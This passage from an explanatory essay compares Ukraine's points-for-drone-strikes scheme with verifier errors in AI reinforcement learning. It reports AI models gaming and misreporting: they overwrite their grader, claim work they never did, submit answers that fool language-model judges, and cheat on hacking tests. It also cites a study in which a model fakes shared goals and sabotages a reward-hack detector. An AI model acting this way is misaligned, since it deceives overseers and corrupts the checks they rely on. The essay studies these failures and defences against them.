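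The judges relied heavily on what the agent had written. Removing the agent's text changed 22.7% of the verdicts, while changing the number or choice of screenshots changed 5% to 7%, about as many as asking the same judge again. An agent that wrote "the file is saved" could therefore get credit for a file it had never saved. Sun and colleagues did not train agents against these 27 judges to test whether agents would learn to do this. But an agent controls its own text, so it could learn to exploit the error.

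*Gaia2* (2026) reports another experiment, in which a language model was part of the verifier during training. On some search tasks, the agent learned to get wrong answers approved by submitting increasingly complicated material that overwhelmed the model. Adding a general check on the style of the output stopped this.

In Sun and colleagues' tests, a majority vote of the three best judges was only about one percentage point more accurate than the best judge alone, because the three tended to make mistakes on the same runs.

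Judging an agent by evidence it didn't write is more promising. In *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a judge that sees the instruction and a video of the screen but none of the agent's text. It rejected about 12% of successful attempts and was right 84.7% of the time overall, while GPT-5.2 rejected about 34% and was right 75.0% of the time. The judge probably did better partly because it was trained on similar recordings and GPT-5.2 was not.

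The verifier in *VeriCUA* (2026) inspects the application after the agent has finished, much as a person might open a folder to see whether a file is there. On tasks in a simulated Android phone, its false acceptance rate was 7.7%, compared with 15.4% for an ordinary vision-language judge. On desktop tasks, the rates were 13.9% and 27.9%. The system gave no verdict in about a fifth of the cases, which a developer can count as failures or pass to a person.

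All these rates depend on the human labels being right. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that an expert rechecked 30 runs that looked like clear successes in an older benchmark and found that 8 had failed. In one of these, the agent was asked to find a picture of a desktop screenshot but chose a phone screenshot. The researchers call 8 in 30 a false positive rate, but it is the share of approved runs that had failed, which can differ greatly from the false acceptance rate.

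### Checkers of written answers

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared language-model judges with rules that match a final answer against an answer key. According to Gupta and Joshi's survey, at least 99% of the answers the rules accepted were correct, but the rules also rejected 7% to 14% of correct answers in mathematics and 42% to 65% in general science, where the same answer can be worded in many ways.

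The language-model judges were more accurate than the rules on a fixed set of answers, but one that the researchers had tuned for the job did worse in training. At about step 450, its reward began to drift away from the true accuracy of the model being trained, because that model had learned to write answers that the judge wrongly approved. The rules' errors only limited the model's final accuracy. They fit the random-error picture reasonably well, while the judge's errors fit the exploitable one.

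Simple patterns fooled judges in up to 77.9% of cases when the judges wrote out their reasoning, but judges that only output a score were much harder to fool. Huang and colleagues recommend using rules wherever they are accurate, and otherwise adding a model that rechecks the answers the rules reject. This combination raised accuracy by 2.3 percentage points and lengthened training by about a quarter.

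In *TinyV* (2025), Xu and colleagues checked 226,000 responses that a rule had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct. The rule had rejected most of these because of differences in wording, format or notation. The false rejection rate can't be calculated from this figure alone, because it also depends on how many correct answers the rule accepted. In training, the wrong rejections slowed the model's early progress and left it with a score of 51.8, compared with 54.5 when the researchers corrected them. Their remedy was a small language model that checks only rejected answers, which added about 6% to the time for each training step. They did not report how many wrong answers it accepts.

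In some experiments, adding random errors to the rewards did little harm. In one that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the reward on 40% of the questions, so *a* − *f* was only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B's score on a standard set of maths problems still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. That is close to what the theory of random errors predicts. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when researchers reversed 30% of the rewards, although an *a* − *f* of 0.4 should only have slowed its learning.

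Wrong answer keys did more damage when their errors resembled the model's own. Researchers replaced correct keys with wrong answers the model had produced, and accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong keys grew, by up to 9.8 percentage points. Each error was tied to a particular question, so the model couldn't trigger it at will. But the errors rewarded mistakes the model already tended to make, so they weren't random.

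Training collapsed most clearly when the verifier was a language model. In one experiment, the judge tended to approve answers with a certain stock opening, and the model learned to produce it until 94% of its outputs consisted of that opening. In another, five of ten training runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly because the model learned to submit empty answers that the judge accepted.

A judge's error rate can also rise as the model it judges improves. One judge without an answer key wrongly accepted 32% of a weak model's incorrect answers and 83% of a strong model's, presumably because a strong model's mistakes look more convincing. The researchers measured this on finished answers, so the result doesn't show what happens during training, but it is a reason to repeat an audit as training goes on.

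Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a version of Alibaba's Qwen. Good results from a Qwen model don't prove that its verifier was good, because one Qwen model improved on a set of maths problems by 29.1 percentage points with correct rewards and by 21.4 with completely random ones. With random rewards, Llama models gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about why, but Qwen may have seen the test problems before.

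### Checkers of computer code

The main weakness of the tests developers use to check code is that they can be too easy, so wrong programs pass. Gupta and Joshi cite an automated attack on tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software problems. For 28.5% of those tasks, the attack found a wrong repair that passed the tests. But these repairs only do harm in training if the model being trained finds them too.

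The best evidence that false acceptances from a real verifier can be nearly harmless comes from an experiment in which researchers trained a model on easy programming exercises. The tests let some wrong programs through, and the reward rose by 8.4 points more than it should have. But accuracy on separate problems was unaffected, and false acceptances did not increase over 800 training steps. The gaps in the tests were scattered, and the model never learned a single strategy that exploited many of them.

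The result was very different when models could fool the checker in the same way on every problem. In one set of logic puzzles, models were supposed to find a general rule, but the checker tested only whether they had labelled the examples correctly. The models learned to list the labels one by one instead. After about 250 training steps, their reward kept rising but their ability to find rules stopped improving.

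Models do worst when they can change the checker. One experiment let Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, overwrite the program that graded it during training. Its first efforts at tampering failed, and it went back to trying to solve the problems for a while, so a developer who checked at that point would have found nothing wrong. Eventually it overwrote the grader in 99.9% of its attempts and solved 1.2% of the problems. But when researchers gave eight models a similar opportunity, only two learned to use it.

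### Learned rewards that a model optimises too far

The classic study of a flawed reward, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), predates most of this work. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgment and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. When they optimised a language model's answers to score well on a small model, that model's scores kept rising, but the large model's scores rose at first and then fell. Increasing the size of the smaller models and the amount of data they were trained on allowed more optimisation before the decline.

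This pattern gave developers a simple warning sign, since they could stop when a trusted measure began to fall. Luo and colleagues have since shown that the sign can fail to appear, because a robot's true success rate can rise along with one serious kind of failure. They also found the older pattern when they optimised more strongly and wrong-drawer attempts had the highest scores. Those attempts came to dominate, and success fell. The same formula predicts both results, depending on how strong the optimisation is.

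Gupta and Joshi describe a reward model that, before training, withstood a standard attack in which researchers search for inputs that raise its score. A language model still learned to exploit it. In a different study, a model's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 71% to 31% after training with a reward model that scores individual steps.

### How often leading models cheat

Some finished models still look for forbidden shortcuts when they are tested. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of 13 leading models on tasks that require software tools and are graded by a script. The models exploited the grader at rates ranging from 0% to 22.3%. When the researchers made the graders harder to exploit, the rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the models succeeded at the tasks as often as before. Much of the cheating therefore depended on weak graders as well as on the models.

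The British government's AI Security Institute, UK AISI, looked for cheating in its tests of hacking skills. It counted a model as cheating if the model went outside the permitted scope or did something the rules explicitly banned, and it never prompted a model to cheat. All five models it studied cheated, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When researchers asked the models about the behaviour afterwards, the models called it wrong less than half the time. The institute describes its rates as lower bounds because it used another language model to search the records for cheating, and that model may have missed some cases.

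### What else a model learns when it learns to cheat

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) examined whether cheating on coding tasks affects behaviour elsewhere. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks whose checkers they knew could be exploited. Around the time the model learned to cheat, it also began to behave worse in unrelated tests. It sometimes pretended to share its developers' goals, and it cooperated with people who had harmful aims. When the researchers asked it to help write a program for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

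Ordinary safety training improved the model's behaviour in conversation but left much of the problem when it worked as an agent. The researchers got better results from a much simpler change, which was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks. It still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The harm therefore seems to have come less from the shortcuts themselves than from learning to do something that appeared to be forbidden.

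The researchers made cheating unusually easy to learn by describing it in advance and choosing tasks on which it worked, so the rates they found don't apply to ordinary training. But the formulas for verifier errors measure the harm of a false acceptance only by its effect on the task being checked, and in this study the worst effects appeared in other tasks.

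## How far the lessons carry over from drone units to trained models

Some failures in the drone scheme look much like failures in training. A brigade got credit for killing eight soldiers although its own video showed that it had not, and a simulated robot earned reward for holding its hand in front of an object it never grasped. The argument that these are the same problem has three premises:

1. Units and models both earn rewards for results.
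2. Both produce the evidence on which the verifier judges them.
3. Both adapt to whatever earns rewards.

If so, both should drift toward whatever the verifier accepts, including its mistakes.

That conclusion also assumes that some mistake is easy to trigger again and earns more than honest work. Random errors mostly slow a model's learning. Similarly, a unit can't learn to exploit a reviewer who occasionally misreads a cloud of smoke, but it can learn to make a kind of claim that reviewers regularly approve and that takes less effort than a real strike. Hitting vehicles that are already disabled might qualify, if reviewers do award points for it.

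### Rewards and evidence

The premise about results holds well for both drone units and trained models, but the rewards affect them differently. A unit gets drones it can use, and it may stop caring about points once it has plenty. Training keeps changing a model, which has no use for its reward, as long as some attempts score higher than others.

The premise that those being scored supply the evidence holds for only some models. An agent that operates a computer and describes its own work is much like a drone crew that films its own strikes. When a model solves a maths problem, the verifier compares the answer itself with a key, so it doesn't rely on the model's account of its work.

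Units also choose which clips to upload, so reviewers in Kyiv may never learn about a strike that a unit prefers not to report. A developer normally has a record of every attempt a model makes, including the failures, and can go back and recheck them. This makes cheating easier to study in training.

### Why soldiers may resist the incentive

Units and models differ most in how they adapt. Soldiers have orders, and they want to survive, protect their comrades and win the war, so they can choose to do things that earn no points, as Red's team did when it burned a log raft. Butusov warned in *Destruction rating* that a false report might damage a commander's career, and a commander who foresees this can decide never to file one. In training, a penalty usually has an effect only after the model has tried the cheat and the developer has caught it.

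The difference between soldiers and models is one of degree, since a language model starts reinforcement learning with habits from its earlier training, and some models rarely cheat even when they could. But reinforcement learning can change those habits directly, while points can tempt a soldier without changing what he cares about.

Foresight can also help people fool a verifier. A dishonest commander who knows how reviewers work could plan a convincing false claim without trial and error. A simple model has to find a trick by chance, though a more capable one may find one by reasoning.

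### Selection among units, training within a model

Points move drones from one unit to another, which resembles natural selection more than training. Suppose two units start with the same number of drones and get the same real results from each, but one exaggerates and so earns 20% more points per drone. If points decided who got every drone, the ratio between the two stocks would grow by 20% a month. After a year the exaggerating unit would have about 90% of the drones, although nobody in either unit had changed their behaviour.

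Selection of this kind cannot favour one behaviour over another that earns the same reward, although training can. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) describes an idealised case in which reward acts as a filter, making accepted answers more common without changing the proportions among them. A model that starts with four correct answers for every accepted wrong one ends with the same ratio. The same holds for any process that only multiplies existing behaviours according to their reward, including selection among units with fixed habits, so selection favours neither an honest unit nor a dishonest one if both earn equal points for each drone.

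Real training differs from the filter because the same parameters produce the answers to every problem, so a change made for one problem affects the others. To measure this, the researchers trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one particular wrong answer. The researchers kept the number of accepted wrong answers fixed and varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

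At the start, about 13% of the model's rewarded answers were wrong. When each wrong answer was rewarded on only one problem, that share fell to 2.5%, because training on the other 63 problems steered the model away from it. When one wrong answer was rewarded on all 64, the share ended at 16% on average, with wide variation between runs. With the learning rate tripled, the share rose by about 60 percentage points. Giving each problem its own parameters removed the effect of sharing.

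Drone units are closer to the version with separate parameters. A trick that one crew discovers stays with that crew until others copy it, although Brave1 studies high scorers for good methods and could spread bad ones too. The scheme is therefore a poor guide to how fast a trick can spread in a model, especially a trick that works on nearly every task.

### Numbers, speed and an enemy

The total number of trials differs less between drone units and trained models than one might expect. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on a reinforcement learning project, describes audits every one to three days, each covering 10,000 to 100,000 training sessions in 147 task environments. Ukraine confirmed about 8,300 hits a day in October 2026.

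But one model can learn from many training sessions, while a unit learns mainly from its own strikes. Averaged across the scheme's roughly 400 units, October's hits come to about 21 per unit per day.

A model can change quickly during training. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one on programming problems with a grader it could fool. Without audits, cheating rose from about a quarter of attempts to more than half in 40 training steps, or roughly 10,000 attempts. An average drone unit would need about 16 months to record that many confirmed hits. Officials in Kyiv can revise the points table while units are still adjusting to the previous version, but a model may adopt a trick before anyone reads the logs.

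Ukraine also has an enemy that reacts. Russian troops build decoys, which cause verifier errors that no Ukrainian intended, and change tactics in ways that make the points table out of date. Al-Majdalani warns that units specialised in whatever earns points can suddenly be poorly suited to what the war requires.

The same enemy limits reward hacking, because a unit that hunts for points while Russian infantry advance may lose its position. Most training tasks have no such check, so a trick that fools a maths verifier will keep working until the developer fixes the verifier.

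### What the safeguards would be in training

Each of the scheme's safeguards has a rough equivalent:

| In the drone scheme | In training |
|---|---|
| A second camera | A second verifier, preferably with different evidence |
| Neighbouring units check claims | A critic model earns reward for finding faults |
| Auditors check claims before submission | Developers test the tasks and the verifier before training |
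| Officials deduct points later | The algorithm penalises attempts that an audit exposes |
| Officials change the points table | Developers change what the reward measures |
| Units receive some drones without points | Part of training does not depend on the verifier |

### Two checks instead of one

Suppose a check accepts 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones. If a claim has to pass two independent checks of this quality, the acceptance rates drop to 81% for true claims (0.9 × 0.9) and 4% for false ones (0.2 × 0.2). False acceptances fall by four-fifths, while false rejections nearly double, from 10% to 19%. If both checks always make the same mistakes, the rates stay at 90% and 20%.

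Most pairs of checks lie between these extremes. If each check accepts a false claim with probability *f*, and their verdicts on false claims have correlation *c*, then both accept a false claim with probability *f*² + *c* × *f*(1 − *f*). The same formula works for true claims with *a* in place of *f*.

*SynthAVE* (2026) provides realistic values for *c*. It used a panel of language models to judge labels for online products, and their errors had a correlation of 0.34 between models from different families and 0.53 within a family. If those values applied here to true and false claims alike, requiring both checks would give:

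| Correlation | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 81% | 4% |
| 0.34 (different families) | 84% | 9% |
| 0.53 (same family) | 86% | 12% |
| 1 (identical errors) | 90% | 20% |

A second judge from the same family would thus let through about three times as many false claims as an independent one.

Adding more judges helps surprisingly little. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were related. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes carried about as much information as two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent.

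Two videos from one drone unit are also only partly independent evidence. They are more independent when used to judge damage than when the target is a good decoy, where they are close to identical. The same people choose both clips, so a unit willing to fake one could fake the other. Footage from a neighbouring unit's drone would be more independent, even if it showed the same view.

Training adds a further difficulty, because a model may learn to produce exactly the cases in which both checks fail. In the earlier invented example, honest attempts earned 0.275 on average and a trick earned 0.40. Requiring a second independent check of the same kind would lower the honest average to about 0.19 and the trick's to 0.16, so honest work would earn more. But if the trick fooled the second check whenever it fooled the first, it would still earn 0.40 while honest work fell to 0.19, so adding the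 check would increase the trick's advantage.

A useful second check therefore has to catch what the first one misses. In *Gaia2*, for example, a style check stopped an agent from overwhelming the main judge with complicated text. The evidence for adding similar judges is much weaker, and Gupta and Joshi list methods for combining judges' votes as untested in reinforcement learning.

### Rivals as critics

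*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to checks by neighbouring units. One model played two roles, solving maths problems and criticising each solution, and a weaker model judged the exchange. The critic received whatever share of the reward the solver didn't, so it gained by exposing faults.

Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy fell as its reward rose. Adding a critic kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer. It raised peak accuracy by only about two percentage points, from 72.6% to 74.7%, but stability matters more than peak accuracy when a developer has no answer key and can't tell when to stop training.

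The critic could fool the judge too. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, even when the solution was correct. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words. Ukrainian units have a similar motive to dispute a rival's true claims.

Neighbouring units may also have seen the battlefield themselves, while the critic had only the problem and the solution. The experiment therefore supports giving someone a reason to look for faults, but it doesn't measure the value of a rival's independent knowledge.

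### Audits before and during training

An audit needs information that the verifier does not have. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves this for training. If a verifier accepts 1,000 answers, the record of answers and verdicts is the same whether all of them are right or 200 are wrong, so analysing that record alone cannot distinguish the two cases. Ukraine's published totals of approved hits likewise cannot show how many approvals were wrong.

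Their experiment shows how much an audit can help. A small model had to replace digits according to rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a wrong answer that ended in the correct two digits. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers checked a random quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to discourage errors, 95.2% were correct.

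Developers can also look for weaknesses in their tests before training, much as Brovdi's auditors check claims before units submit them. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, 16 sample programs per task were enough to predict where weak tests would reward wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the expected false acceptances.

Testing before training can't find every shortcut, because the model changes as it trains. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) first had an agent search the training environments for shortcuts, then kept auditing during training to catch new ones. *Avalon-M1* looked for suspicious signs, such as attempts to read the grader's files, and for large groups of sessions with identical scores. It also rebuilt the work from the three highest-scoring sessions in each environment to see what it did. A points scheme could copy that last step by rechecking its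 top scorers in detail each month.

### Penalties after the fact

Cancelling the reward for a cheat may not be enough to stop it. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a problem, of which 4 cheat and earn 1 while 12 fail honestly and earn 0. The average is 0.25, so each cheat is 0.75 above it, and training reinforces the cheats. If an audit resets the cheats' rewards to 0, all 16 attempts score the same and the model learns nothing from the problem. If the audit sets those rewards to −1 instead, the average becomes −0.25 and each cheat is 0.75 below it, so training discourages cheating as strongly as it would have reinforced it without the audit.

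Li, Wang and colleagues found the same difference in practice. In one comparison, where they audited the same kind of attempts with each correction, cheating ended at 46% when a caught cheat earned the same as an honest failure, and at 0.04% with the penalty.

The choice of what to audit mattered as much. When the researchers checked a random third of the accepted attempts, cheating ended at 36% to 56% despite the penalty, compared with 53% when they checked nothing. Random checks left an incentive to cheat. In the simplified example, a cheat would earn 1 two times in three and −1 one time in three, averaging about 0.33, which is still more than an honest failure earns.

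They got much better results by starting the audits with the problems on which the fewest attempts had passed. An attempt that cheats on one of these problems scores furthest above the average, so training would reinforce it most. Cheating fell to nearly zero within about ten steps, and the audits needed only about half as many checks. But they assumed that the audit was always right, and their runs were short and used small models.

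For drone units, the equivalent of resetting the reward is taking back the points for a false claim. If reviewers caught one inflated claim in four and only took back the points, a unit would keep three-quarters of what it gained by inflating. To make inflation unprofitable, they would also have to impose a fine of more than three times the gain from each claim they caught. Butusov doesn't say whether the 300 points that the brigade lost in the December 2024 case included a fine. The threat to a commander's career may deter inflation more than losing points or being fined.

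Penalties on detectable cheats can also fail to suppress undetectable ones, as *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) found in six small environments. The researchers had tuned those environments to produce this result, so it shows that the problem is possible but not how common it is. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that confirmed cheating stayed below 2% throughout training, but that figure excludes any cheats the grader missed.

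### Changing what earns a reward

Ukraine can respond to a new threat by changing the points table, as it did when it offered five times as many points for jet drones. Developers can change a reward too, but a more accurate verifier doesn't help if the reward measures the wrong thing. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied this in models that answered medical and science questions and earned reward for meeting a list of criteria. It reports that a stronger verifier reduced cheating but didn't end it. Even with the stronger verifier, judges who didn't use the list preferred the untrained model's answers on 78% of prompts, according to Gupta and Joshi.

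One possible change is to reward the steps that lead to a result. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a task in which a model explained why a security program had allowed or blocked a request. The researchers could calculate exactly which facts had decided each case, so they could give every explanation a true score between 0 and 1. The model started at 0.73.

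Training on the true score raised it to 0.87. Rewarding only the right decision left it at 0.71, because nearly every attempt soon earned full reward, leaving the model nothing more to learn from. A third verifier checked whether the facts in an explanation were enough to justify the decision but did not penalize irrelevant ones. The model learned to list eight facts when three were enough. That verifier's score rose to 0.94 while the true score fell to 0.67.

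Rewarding steps therefore helped when the verifier judged them exactly and did harm when it was too lenient. This is a reason for Ukraine to be cautious about awarding points for reconnaissance or innovation. A unit could earn points by reporting many sightings of little value if reviewers checked only that each sighting was real.

When developers repair a verifier, it also matters which errors they fix. In the multiplication experiment, two repairs that removed the same number of errors led to accuracies up to 38 percentage points apart. The better repairs removed wrong answers that the model already tended to give on many problems.

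### Support that does not depend on the verifier

Central supply limits how far points can shift drones between units. In the example of the exaggerating unit, suppose half of all drones are divided equally and the other half are allocated by points. The exaggerating unit's share then settles at about 54% instead of growing toward 100%. This works even if nobody detects the exaggeration, but central supply also protects weak units from losing drones.

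The closest equivalent in training is the KL penalty, which keeps a model near its starting point and has the same drawback. Suppose a model starts with 20% correct answers, 5% wrong answers that the verifier accepts and 75% that it rejects. In the idealised filter, training without a penalty would end at 80% correct answers and 20% accepted wrong answers. A penalty might stop it at 40% and 10%, halving both. Moya and colleagues proved that this kind of restraint can't guarantee fewer accepted wrong answers without also sacrificing correct ones, because it adds no information about which are which.

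### Does the scheme add anything to the experiments?

The drone scheme adds only anecdotes about how verifier errors change learning. Researchers who train models can set a verifier's error rates, compare runs with and without a safeguard, and check which answers were right. Outsiders can do none of this with the scheme, and much of the evidence of misbehaviour comes from a handful of soldiers. Dymytro's complaint to the BBC, for example, is no reason to revise a result from a controlled experiment.

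Most of these experiments begin after researchers have settled the questions that cause trouble in Ukraine. The researchers decide what counts as success, record every attempt and know which model made it. In Ukraine's scheme, units choose what to submit, real strikes go unfilmed, several units claim the same tank, and officials disagree about what a tank is worth. Developers can face similar questions when several agents share a task or when good work leaves little evidence.

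The scheme can therefore suggest experiments. Researchers could let agents choose which recordings to submit and see whether they drift toward tasks that are easy to film. They could also have two agents claim the same result, or compare rules for awarding points for a damaged tank. Any of these experiments could show that the worry is misplaced for models, which more reports from the front could not do.
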